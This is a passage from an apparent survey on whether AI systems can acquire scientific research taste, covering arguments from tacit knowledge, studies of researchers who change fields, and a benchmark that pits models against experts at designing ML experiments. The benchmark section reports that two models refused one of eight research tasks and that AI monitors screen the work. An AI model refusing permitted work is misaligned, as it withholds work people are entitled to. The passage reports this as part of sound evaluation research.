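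Collective knowledge is the hardest case, and the closest to taste. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional and was written by a physics professor, but the physicists recognized it as fringe and chose not to study it. Their reasons included its style, its unfamiliar journal and author, and a suspicious pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking to one another in small groups, which language models cannot join.

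But several of those reasons are easy to check in public records. A model can look up an author's publications or count how often a journal's authors cite each other. Collins and Thorne grant that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone, but they reply that a statistical rule would also reject every radical new idea, because at first nobody has written about it. This is a good objection to a rule that only measures popularity, but a model could also examine the argument itself. One could test whether conversation is necessary by asking models and physicists to distinguish papers that later proved important from papers that came to nothing, using only papers written after the models' training data end.

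Collins and Thorne also claim that language models seem to get cleverer mostly because human writing about a problem becomes more settled. This is hard to reconcile with mathematics, where models have solved some of the problems collected by Paul Erdős, as Georgescu and Narayanamurti acknowledge. They explain the exception by saying that mathematicians write down an unusually large share of what they know. If so, the need to learn a field by taking part in it depends on how much of its knowledge is written down, which varies between fields.

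Philosophers also disagree about whether AI can have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire it in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns the internal structure that explains a system's behaviour. A model could have such a structure for grammar without knowing what gravitational-wave physicists said to each other last week. So Budding's argument removes a general objection to AI having tacit knowledge, but leaves open whether AI can acquire the particular knowledge Collins has in mind.

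Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining an expert community and learning from its conversation, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. They add that even Collins lacked something, because he had not first served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

### Reed's case against mastery from inside a datacenter

Collins's argument concerns knowledge that somebody already has. A newer argument concerns knowledge that may not exist anywhere yet. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes that automating AI research would soon produce an AI that surpasses people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to get better at its own tests without getting much better at work outside. His argument has four premises:

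1. Most skills come only with practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies do not have data that would let a model practice.
3. Better sample efficiency would not help, because the data usually do not exist.
4. Simulated or synthetic data would not fill the gap.

He concludes that AI will have to get the data by working throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed supports premise 1 with the uneven abilities of current AI. Models could outscore law graduates on the bar exam when they were far from able to practice law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on each exercise to correct a single observed failure. Reed thinks AI companies would not need to buy exercises this narrow if general skill came easily.

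The obvious reply is that an AI trained on enough different tasks may develop a general ability to learn. One reader told Reed that models sometimes generalize suddenly after long training, though nobody knows where the threshold lies. Reed himself quotes a researcher's remark that larger models used to bring many new abilities at once, so broad gains have happened before, by a different method. This reply weakens premise 1 without defeating it, because a good general learner would need less practice in virology, perhaps much less, but would still need some. Today's training exercises are also poor evidence about how well a future learning method would work.

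Premise 2 depends on the difference between describing a task and doing it. Reed argues that for most work, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of the steps. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the written code is the work itself.

The best reply to this argument is that experts could record what they do. This is easier in science than in most of Reed's examples, which include winning a knife fight and negotiating with the Houthis, because many instruments already save their data and a lab notebook may contain the plan, the result and the next plan. An AI could learn a good deal about experimental taste from such records, so the reply succeeds in well-documented fields. But the records normally contain results only for experiments that somebody ran. If a virologist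 considered four experiments and chose one, the log cannot show whether another would have been more informative. The records are missing more about problem choice, because a researcher may reject a whole direction without leaving any data about it.

Premise 3 is Reed's reply to forecasters such as Kokotajlo, who expect automated researchers to invent AI that learns from far less data. Reed doubts that the data efficiency of algorithms has improved as much as people suppose, and attributes much of the past progress to better data. His main point is that a learner, however efficient, learns nothing about a task if it has no data on it.

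However, a learner could learn on the job, as a new member of a laboratory does, so it does not need all its data in advance. Reed replies that automated researchers could not design such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That seems too strong, because they could test it on past problems. For example, they could give competing algorithms the virology results published up to some date, reveal later results one at a time, and see which algorithm improved fastest. An algorithm that also did well on old results from chemistry and geology would be a reasonable choice for a new field.

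So learning on the job is a good answer to the claim that sample efficiency won't help. But Reed's conclusion still partly holds, because an AI must be given the job before it can learn this way. How long it then takes to learn depends on how many results it needs and how long each takes to arrive.

Reed gives two reasons for premise 4. First, an AI cannot check whether it is improving at a skill if it cannot observe real success. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which AI models fix faults in real software. The second reason, which he considers more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only as they buy and sell, so no simulation can contain it beforehand.

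Hayek's point applies only weakly to the natural sciences. Whether a virus infects a cell does not depend on anyone's preferences, and the fact exists before anyone measures it. (Other virologists' views about which results are important are closer to a market.) Reed's point about checking is more serious for science. A simulation accurate enough to replace an experiment on infected cells would have to include the biology that the experiment was supposed to discover.

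Automated laboratories offer a way around both reasons. If robots ran the experiments, an AI could get real results without entering the rest of the economy. Reed allows that AI companies might recreate parts of the economy for themselves, but expects this to be slow and costly too. In a science whose experiments robots can perform, the data would not have to come from wide deployment, though automation would not make the cells grow faster.

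Together, the replies leave a weaker version of Reed's argument. AI must have contact with each field to learn that field's taste, but for many sciences that could mean good records and a few laboratories rather than thousands of businesses. This version is compatible with claim (b), that one way of learning judgment works in every field, but hard to reconcile with claim (a), that the same judgment works in every field.

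### Work that is easy to measure

Reed's worry about checking success would apply even within one field. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar observation about AI progress in general. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy spent months adjusting the training of a small language model by hand, then let an AI agent (a model that carries out many-step tasks by itself) work on it for one night. The agent found improvements he had overlooked, including some that depended on one another in ways a person can easily miss.

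Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves from work that has an objective score. But he does not expect gains in such work to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said.

Karpathy's experience supports both sides. After one night of quick experiments, the agent did better than an expert's intuition, which counts against the view that good experimental choices always require a long apprenticeship. But the agent had a score that immediately showed whether each change had worked, and no comparable measure shows whether a research direction will matter in five years. Karpathy's remark is one researcher's impression, and it distinguishes measurable from less measurable work, rather than one field from another. A virology problem with a clear score might therefore suit an AI better than choosing a research program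 in machine learning.

### Taste as a stock of experience

Oliver Sourbut describes taste as capital that loses value when research moves on. If he is right, even a complete record of what today's experts know would become less useful over time. In his account, researchers form habits of choice by running experiments and seeing which ones they learn from. Each discovery moves the field into less familiar conditions, where those habits are less reliable, so researchers have to keep experimenting to keep their taste current.

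Sourbut thinks an AI could initially gain a good deal of taste from textbooks, research logs and interviews with experts. How long the gain would last depends on the field. For example, if half of a field's taste went out of date every two years, an AI that absorbed all of it and then saw no new results would have a quarter left after four years. If the halving took ten years, it would still have about three quarters left after four. Nobody has measured these rates, but Sourbut suggests they may be easier to estimate than how widely taste generalizes. One could estimate them by asking researchers who left a field two, five and ten years ago to rank recent experiments whose results are known.

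Sourbut expects that if an AI tried to make up for outdated taste by thinking harder, the benefit would fall off steeply until new results came in. He asks the reader to imagine a researcher who is inhumanly fast, reasons better than anyone, and has as much general knowledge as the rest of the world combined. This researcher would plan better experiments but would still have to run them.

He also separates three things that make research productive: how many experiments a researcher can run, how much the researcher learns from each result, and how informative the chosen experiments are. People often use "sample efficiency" for both of the last two, but an AI could be excellent at one and poor at the other. It might draw every possible conclusion from a table of virology results and still have little idea which experiment to run next, so a breakthrough in learning from given data would not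 automatically bring good experimental taste.

### Judgment in an economic model of science

Economists have tried to work out what AI would do for science if human judgment stayed hard to replace. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), define judgment as the ability to evaluate the practical and normative significance of actual and possible states of the world. It includes sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and drawing analogies, so it covers much of research taste. Their model divides research into four stages:

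scientific productivity = question generation × idea generation × experimental design × testing

A team searching for a drug might notice that no known molecule binds to a faulty protein, identify a family of molecules that could, pick candidates from it, and test them.

Judgment is especially important when the team looks for an idea. The model treats a new idea as a combination of existing ones. With A existing ideas there are 2^A − 1 possible combinations, far too many to examine. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team can usefully search only about 0.69 × A of them. With just 30 ideas, there are more than a billion combinations, and the team considers about 21. If each has the same small chance of being good enough to pursue, the chance of finding at least one is:

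p = 1 − e^(−q × 0.69A)

Here q is the chance that any one combination is good enough. Good judgment raises q by helping the team choose a better set of 21 combinations, and it also helps the team recognize a good idea. If better judgment doubles q from 1% to 2%, the team's chance of success rises from about 19% to about 34%.

Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most where large amounts of data exist, as with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They expect human judgment to keep its advantage where data are sparse, and assume that effective judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years. Because this assumption is a premise of their model, their results show what follows if it is true but are not evidence for it.

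The model is less helpful about slow experiments. It multiplies the four stages together, so a tenfold improvement in each of the first three makes science a thousand times as productive, even if testing does not improve at all. But a project's total time is the sum of the time spent on each stage. If a project spends a month on each stage and AI makes the first three ten times as fast, the project still takes 1.3 months instead of four, a gain of about threefold.

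Multiplication makes sense if better ideas make each test more valuable, but less sense when there are already more good ideas than can be tested. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a bottleneck at any stage can hold science back. They also cite work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which the tasks that improve slowest limit the whole economy. In that model, output is only 4% above its usual path after 20 years, even with growing automation.

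### Missing expertise and slow experiments

The length of an experiment needs separate attention, as a hypothetical example shows. Two projects each take 40 experiments, and each experiment has to finish before the researcher can design the next. Better taste halves the number of experiments in both.

| | Experiments of 5 hours | Experiments of two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| With ordinary taste (40 experiments) | 200 hours | 80 weeks |
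| With better taste (20 experiments) | 100 hours | 40 weeks |
| Time saved | 100 hours | 40 weeks |

Good taste saves far more time on the slow project, so it is more valuable there. But that project still takes 40 weeks. Even if the AI improved again and needed only ten experiments, the results would take 20 weeks. Better judgment would therefore speed up slow sciences, as forecasters say, but critics are right that these sciences would still not be fast.

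The length of an experiment also affects how soon an AI can acquire the better taste. Suppose it first has to see the results of 200 experiments in the field. Running them one after another takes about six weeks if each lasts five hours, and nearly eight years if each lasts two weeks. If published results or good logs already contain 200 suitable examples, the AI may not have to wait at all. If a hundred laboratories run the two-week experiments in parallel, it gets all 200 results in four weeks, but it can use what it has learned to choose experiments only once, after the first hundred.

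Existing records could thus remove much of the need for expertise without making new experiments any shorter. More laboratories would shorten the wait only where the experiments do not depend on one another.

A lack of expertise and slow feedback are separate limits, and a researcher can face either one alone. An experienced virologist may know which experiment to run and still have to wait two weeks for the cells. An AI with instant access to an accurate simulation of an unfamiliar field would not have to wait, but at first it would not know which experiments were worth running.

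## Human researchers who work outside their own field

A scientist who moves to a new field is in some ways like an AI that has learned its research judgment elsewhere. The scientist has training and a record of good decisions, but lacks the new field's facts and habits. If research taste is general, experienced researchers should do well soon after such a move. Economists have studied people who change fields, outsiders who solve a field's problems, and outsiders who judge its proposals. Few of these studies measure taste directly. A newcomer's paper may fail because of poor judgment, or because the newcomer lacks a technique, the right colleagues or a name that reviewers recognize.

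### The cost of changing fields

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) provides the most extensive evidence that researchers' work has less impact when they move away from their usual area. It measured how far each of millions of papers and patents departed from its authors' earlier work. For papers, it compared the journals a researcher's new paper cites with those the researcher had cited before. The measure ranges from almost no pivot, when the paper draws on the old mix of journals, to a complete pivot, when it cites none of them. Impact fell steeply as researchers moved further. The decline appears in nearly every part of science and patenting, and it has grown over the past five decades.

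A review of an earlier version, The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but questions measuring pivots by journals rather than fields. A biologist who applies new statistics to an old question may cite many new journals without changing subject. The reviewer also suggests that the timing of rewards could explain some of the penalty. If readers take longer to recognize work that crosses fields, early citation counts will understate its value.

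People who change subject are not a random sample of researchers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less often than average in the first twelve years of their careers, and more often after that. One possible reason for the early pattern is that young researchers leave topics on which they are making little progress, and some of them might have written weak papers on any topic. Later, success may bring the money and staff that make a switch possible. Switching could therefore look harmful among young scientists and beneficial among older ones even if it had no effect on anyone's work.

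Struggling researchers may be more likely to change fields, which could explain why work outside a researcher's own field tends to do worse. To test this, Hill and colleagues studied events that researchers did not choose, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew people from many fields into work on the virus. They still found a substantial penalty for changing fields, so struggling researchers probably don't account for all of it. But scientists chose whether to respond to the pandemic, and those who did often worked in a hurry, so both factors could have contributed to the penalty.

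*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that PhD applicants from other disciplines also face a penalty in admissions, before they have much reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the penalty, which suggests that it arises partly because committees doubt whether these applicants will fit in. But the students who switched also graduated less often than other students, and were no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations. If committees hold applicants from other disciplines to a higher standard, those who get in should be unusually strong, which makes their lower graduation rate more surprising. However, someone who has left one discipline may be more willing to leave another, and students quit doctorates for many reasons besides bad research judgment.

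### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) offers a reason why changing fields may be getting harder. People are born knowing very little and learn at a limited rate, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation must learn more before it can add anything. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves less of their lives for research, or they can learn a narrower area and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

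Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch technological areas from one patent to the next. (Jones left teams out of this last measure because a team can enter a new area by adding a member who already knows it.)

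He also compared fields. As a rough measure of how much knowledge lies behind a patent, he counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In fields where this count was higher, inventors worked in bigger teams and specialized more, but they did not start inventing later. Jones attributes this to people choosing their fields. If one field required many more years of study for the same income, few would enter it, so inventors in demanding fields study for about as long as everyone else and master a smaller part of the subject.

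Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample. An inventor may also stay in one area because an employer pays for work there, rather than because moving to another is too difficult.

Even if Jones is right, he describes a burden of knowledge, and it is unclear how much of that burden is taste. Hoff could not design the chip, but he judged correctly that it was worth designing. The trend towards specialization would look much the same if good judgment were general but people needed more and more facts before they could use it. Specialists may also produce work that combines distant fields by joining teams, since, as *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* points out, a team can take ideas from any area in which one of its members specializes.

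### Outsiders on InnoCentive

Other studies suggest that distance from a field can be an advantage. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash prizes for solutions to scientific problems. Most of the firms had already tried to solve their problems, sometimes for years. They awarded prizes for 49 of the problems, without knowing who had sent each solution.

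Jeppesen and Lakhani think outsiders can help because they represent a problem differently and use different methods to solve it. They cite a chemical engineering problem that had long held up a firm until a physicist solved it with principles from electromagnetism.

To test the idea, Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Of the 320 people who gave complete answers, 39 had won. After adjusting for hours worked and other differences, they report that each step away from a solver's own field increased the odds of winning by 3.3%. If this is a proportional increase, a complete outsider's odds were about a fifth higher than a complete insider's. If it is in percentage points, the effect is much larger, since only about one respondent in eight had won.

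The evidence is weak. The standard error was 1.7%, about half the size of the effect, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. The solvers also rated for themselves how far the problem was from their own field. The winners did this after winning, so they might have remembered the problem as more foreign than it seemed at the time.

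The winners do not seem to have been generalists. People who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, slightly more likely to win. Nearly three quarters of winners based their solution at least partly on an existing one, their own or someone else's. A typical successful outsider may therefore have been a specialist who noticed that a method from one field would work in another. Transferring one method this way requires much less than general research taste.

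InnoCentive also did part of the outsiders' work by helping each firm write a problem statement of two or three pages that scientists from many backgrounds could understand, with criteria for an acceptable answer. The solvers chose a problem from a list, but the firms had already decided that each one was worth solving, so the study provides very little evidence about how well outsiders choose problems.

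### Why outsiders can win contests and still do worse on average

Firms had no reason to post a problem on InnoCentive if their own specialists could solve it with their field's standard methods. The posted problems were therefore ones on which insiders had an unusually poor record, and outsiders' advantage on them may disappear on ordinary problems.

The entrants selected themselves too. An average of about 240 people opened each problem statement, but only about ten sent in a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani corrected for this with a statistical model that first estimates who will submit and then, allowing for that, who will win. But the model covers only people who opened a problem statement, so it cannot correct for those who read only the short summary.

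Their results for women illustrate how much such choices could matter. Among the survey respondents, 22% of the women had won (7 of 32), compared with 11% of the men (32 of 288). Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that science has kept many talented women at its margins, where they develop different perspectives. But they also found that women who opened a problem were less likely than men to submit a solution, and they suggest that women may hold back until they are fairly sure of an answer. People working outside their own field may also hold back for this reason.

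Invented numbers can illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose insiders feel able to attempt any problem in their field, while outsiders attempt a problem only if its statement reminds them of a method they know.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Read the problem | 20 | 1,000 |
| Submit a solution | 20 | 10 |
| Solve it | 2 | 2 |
| Success rate among those who submit | 10% | 20% |
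| Success rate among all who read it | 10% | 0.2% |

Outsiders who submit a solution are twice as likely to succeed as insiders who submit one, although an insider picked at random is 50 times as likely to solve the problem as a random outsider. Scientists who change fields are usually more like the random outsiders, because they commit to a field for years and most of its problems won't suit a method they already know. A study of average impact also counts every failure, whereas a firm on InnoCentive needs only one good answer.

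If this explanation is right, the pivot penalty and the InnoCentive result can both be true. It also fits the more moderate view that outsiders do best when their own field is not too distant. Matt Clancy's newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* reviews three papers that suggest the most useful new knowledge for researchers is distinct from what they know but close to it. Jeppesen and Lakhani found no significant sign that the advantage of distance levels off or reverses, but with 39 winners they could easily have missed such an effect.

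### Outsiders who arrive after a star dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied outsiders who chose their own questions, which makes the study more relevant to problem choice than InnoCentive, where outsiders answered other people's questions. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published. They estimated the effect of a death as the change in how much other scientists published in the subfield from before the death to after it, minus the same change in similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

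After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield and everybody else published more. In a working-paper version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that non-collaborators published 8.6% more on average. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They drew on a different scientific literature, and many came from people who had not been active in the subfield before. While the star was alive, these outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and only rarely because the star blocked their grants or papers.

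So at least some outsiders can choose questions that a field comes to value. Outsiders' plans did not cause the stars' deaths, so the comparison is good evidence that outsiders changed these subfields. It is weaker evidence that their judgment was as good there as in their own fields. They chose which subfields to enter, and Azoulay and colleagues find that they entered only those that were less resistant to outside ideas. The comparison also follows subfields rather than people. A newcomer who wrote a highly cited paper in the star's subfield might have written a better one in their own field.

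Most of these moves were probably also short. The typical subfield contained about 60 articles when the star died, and half the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no articles in common, so a yeast biologist could count as an outsider to another yeast biologist's subfield. Such a move might be a small pivot with a small penalty by Hill and colleagues' measure. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

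### Judging proposals from near and far

Publications depend on a researcher's skill at carrying out the work as well as their judgment. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) came closer to isolating judgment by studying people who only evaluated others' ideas. They worked with a US medical school offering grants for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The school recruited 142 of its researchers as evaluators, some specialists in these diseases and others from elsewhere in medicine. Each evaluator scored 15 of the 150 proposals. Evaluators and applicants did not know one another's identities.

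Boudreau and colleagues assigned the proposals at random, so evaluators could not pick the ones that suited their own backgrounds. The experiment therefore avoids the main weakness of the other studies.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, which would not happen if judgment carried over completely. Differences in distance accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. This is a large effect, since scores typically varied by only 1.7 points once the researchers had allowed for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that relying on the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking. That is a large change, given that shuffling 150 proposals at random would move the average one by about 50 places.

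Their explanation is that experts notice more. An outsider can see the appeal of a new treatment but may miss a practical difficulty that an experienced specialist spots at once. This would make outsiders too generous. It also implies that part of what they lack is experimental taste, since noticing that an experiment won't work is a large part of designing a good one. Boudreau and colleagues also considered whether the specialists were marking down their competitors, but other patterns in the scores did not fit this.

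However, nobody knew how good the proposals really were, so the experiment cannot show who was right. Boudreau and colleagues think the experts' ranking was more meaningful, especially for the best proposals, but the experts may also have been too harsh. All the evaluators worked at the same medical school, so even those furthest from a proposal's field knew a good deal about medicine. A physicist or a machine learning researcher might have done much worse.

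Expert evaluators gave low scores to the most novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that the evaluators misunderstood ideas from outside the established way of thinking, but could not rule out that very novel proposals turn out worse on average. If their suspicion is right, even a specialist's judgment becomes less reliable as a field moves into unfamiliar territory, much as Sourbut's account of taste would predict.

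### What psychology adds

Psychologists have studied the same question with simpler tasks. They call it near transfer when a skill helps with a similar task and far transfer when it helps with a very different one. They long disagreed about whether far transfer happens, partly because they meant different things by "far". In 2002, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed describing each case by what the person learned and how much the context changed. They divided context into six dimensions: the subject, the physical setting, the time since learning, the purpose, the social setting and the form of the task, such as written or spoken.

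Their framework also separates cases where people have to recognize for themselves that an old skill applies from cases where they are told to use it. The physicist who solved the chemical engineering problem had to recognize that electromagnetism was relevant, whereas a physicist asked by a chemist for help with electromagnetism would only have had to apply it.

Later meta-analyses have found little far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones practised. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues pooled results on several kinds of training, including memory exercises, video games and music. Trainees got better at tasks similar to those they had practised, but far transfer almost disappeared once the researchers corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. This is good evidence against the idea that hard mental exercise improves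 thinking in general. It is less informative about scientists, who train for years rather than weeks and whose old and new fields may have a lot in common.

Research on expertise helps explain why skill in one field fails to transfer to another. As Boudreau and colleagues describe it, experts take in more detail than novices and see patterns in it, often instantly, because they have accumulated so much knowledge of their subject. Outside that subject, their performance can drop sharply, sometimes below that of a simple statistical formula.

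Psychologists also dispute whether creativity is general. John Baer, who thinks it is mostly specific to a kind of task, had judges rate the same people's poems, stories and collages, and found that a high score on one did little to predict scores on the others. Jonathan Plucker argued that the answer depends on the method, since questionnaires about people's creative activities and achievements make creativity look much more general. This debate bears mainly on claim (c), that people who are good in one field tend to be good in others. That could be true of scientists simply because intelligence, persistence and funding help in every field.

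### Reading every field and practising in few

Unlike the people in these studies, a large language model has read a great deal in almost every field but has practiced, if at all, mostly in a few, such as programming. People normally learn a field's facts and gain experience in it during the same years, so studies of people cannot easily separate the two.

Some of the difficulties humans face when changing fields should matter much less for AI. Jones's argument depends on each person having to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI company can train a model once and copy it. A model also doesn't need recommendation letters. An AI could therefore largely escape the pivot penalty if it comes mostly from missing facts and contacts. But reading would help much less if the penalty comes mostly from a lack of practice, and Nanda's warning that taste often translates poorly from other fields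 would then apply to AI as well. Hill and colleagues did not separate these causes. The failed attempts to build a TEA laser from written accounts suggest that practice matters for technique, but they provide little evidence about how much it matters for taste.

An AI might be especially good at what the winning outsiders on InnoCentive did, because it knows methods from thousands of fields and could try each of them on a difficult problem. But InnoCentive worked partly because its solvers differed from one another. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, but it stays at 1% if 100 copies of a model all try the same idea. The chance for real copies would fall in between, since their answers vary and a user could tell each copy to start from a different field.

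The AI would also have to know when one of its methods fits. Most outsiders who looked at a problem on InnoCentive submitted nothing, and this restraint may explain much of the success of those who did submit. An AI that answered every problem would have a success rate more like the bottom row of the table. That rate would hardly matter if a computer could check each answer in seconds, but it would be a serious problem if each check took months in a laboratory. 58% of the InnoCentive problems required solvers to show that their solution worked in practice.

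Researchers could use the grant experiment to test how much judgment an AI gets from reading alone. They could have a model score the same 150 proposals and check whether its scores were closer to those of the specialists or those of the more distant evaluators. If a model given the relevant literature still scored the proposals as generously as the outsiders did, it would probably be missing flaws that specialists learn to see through practice. If it found the same flaws as the specialists, much of their advantage would have come from published knowledge.

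## Tests of experiment design in AI research

Machine learning is a convenient field for testing experimental taste, because a computer can finish many experiments within hours and score the results exactly. But most tests measure taste together with other skills. An AI that does badly on a research task may have chosen poor experiments or written faulty code for good ones. Tests that ask a model to rank finished papers avoid this problem, but they cannot show whether the model would have chosen well before anyone knew the results. TasteVal, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026, has one AI design experiments and another code them, and scores the designs by what they achieve. It contributed to Lifland's higher estimates of AI taste that August, before it was published.

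### One AI to design experiments and another to run them

Jaffe and Sherburn call the model they are testing the Researcher. It reads the task, examines the data, searches the web and describes in words the experiment it wants, but it cannot run the experiment itself. A second AI, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The Coder is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder has to mark the experiment as failed and explain what was missing. Otherwise, a good Coder could make up for a weak Researcher's omissions by filling the gaps with sensible choices. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and another rejects reports that contain research advice.

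The eight tasks are secret so that companies cannot train future models on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar task that they did not use. The Researcher has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text, with all languages weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An obvious first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which requires repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher then has to decide whether that much repetition does harm, and whether to remove menus and cookie notices if that leaves even less Zulu. There is no rule for deciding these questions, and testing each one takes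 a training run.

The real tasks involve text or images and include choosing training data, adapting existing models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt must finish within 120 hours and can use a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, for up to 40 hours. The Researcher's thinking time does not count towards the 40 hours. It can run only one experiment at a time, so it can learn from each result before designing the next. During the attempt it sees scores on one dataset, but its final score comes from another that it never sees.

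For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours, then directed the same Coder under the same budgets, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Every model attempted each task six times and all six attempts counted, so the comparison is between a model's typical attempt and the best of about three experts' attempts.

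### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours

If the expert baseline reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2, and the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. This is more like giving the expert a chip that runs twice as fast than giving the expert two chips, because a second chip would allow more experiments at once but no more rounds of learning from the results.

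Two attempts seldom end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If a model needs its whole budget of 40 hours to reach its final score, and the expert passed that score after four hours, the multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

Jaffe and Sherburn then take a geometric mean across tasks. A model with a multiplier of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another has a mean of 2, the square root of 8 × 0.5. A mean above 1 can therefore include tasks on which experts are still better. The measure also works badly for models far from expert level, so they compare the weakest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, and convert the results into expert units.

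### Models against experts

The table gives results for some of the 20 models, at each model's highest tested setting. In the last column, the expert baseline is 1 and a deliberately naive solution is 0.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
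| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, most of which was salary. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight, but rescoring everyone on the other seven barely changed their results.

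The intervals also assume a fixed expert baseline. They account for the choice of tasks and for luck in the models' attempts, but not for the chance that three other specialists would have set a higher or lower baseline. This could matter because the experts' performance varied a lot. The conclusion that the best models now match strong specialists on these tasks is fairly safe, but the figure of 2.3 is less reliable. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's multiplier.

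Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder might have put one side at a disadvantage. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it had with a separate Coder, so the split probably did not disadvantage the models. There was no such check for the experts. The monitor rejected between five and six descriptions in a typical expert's attempt, mostly for leaving something out, compared with about one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. Rejections became much rarer by the end of the experts' attempts, which suggests they were learning how to instruct the Coder as they worked. Rejected experiments used none of the 40 hours, but some experts may also notice useful things while writing their own code that they would miss in a report.

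Opus 5.0 seems to do better with more thinking. Its multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest effort tested to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version that had to keep working during each experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. They estimate that this version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, although the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no improvement. In these attempts the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, as Nanda advises human researchers to do, and listed the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. More thinking may therefore replace some experiments, at least while new results keep arriving.

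### Why the multiplier grows faster than the scores

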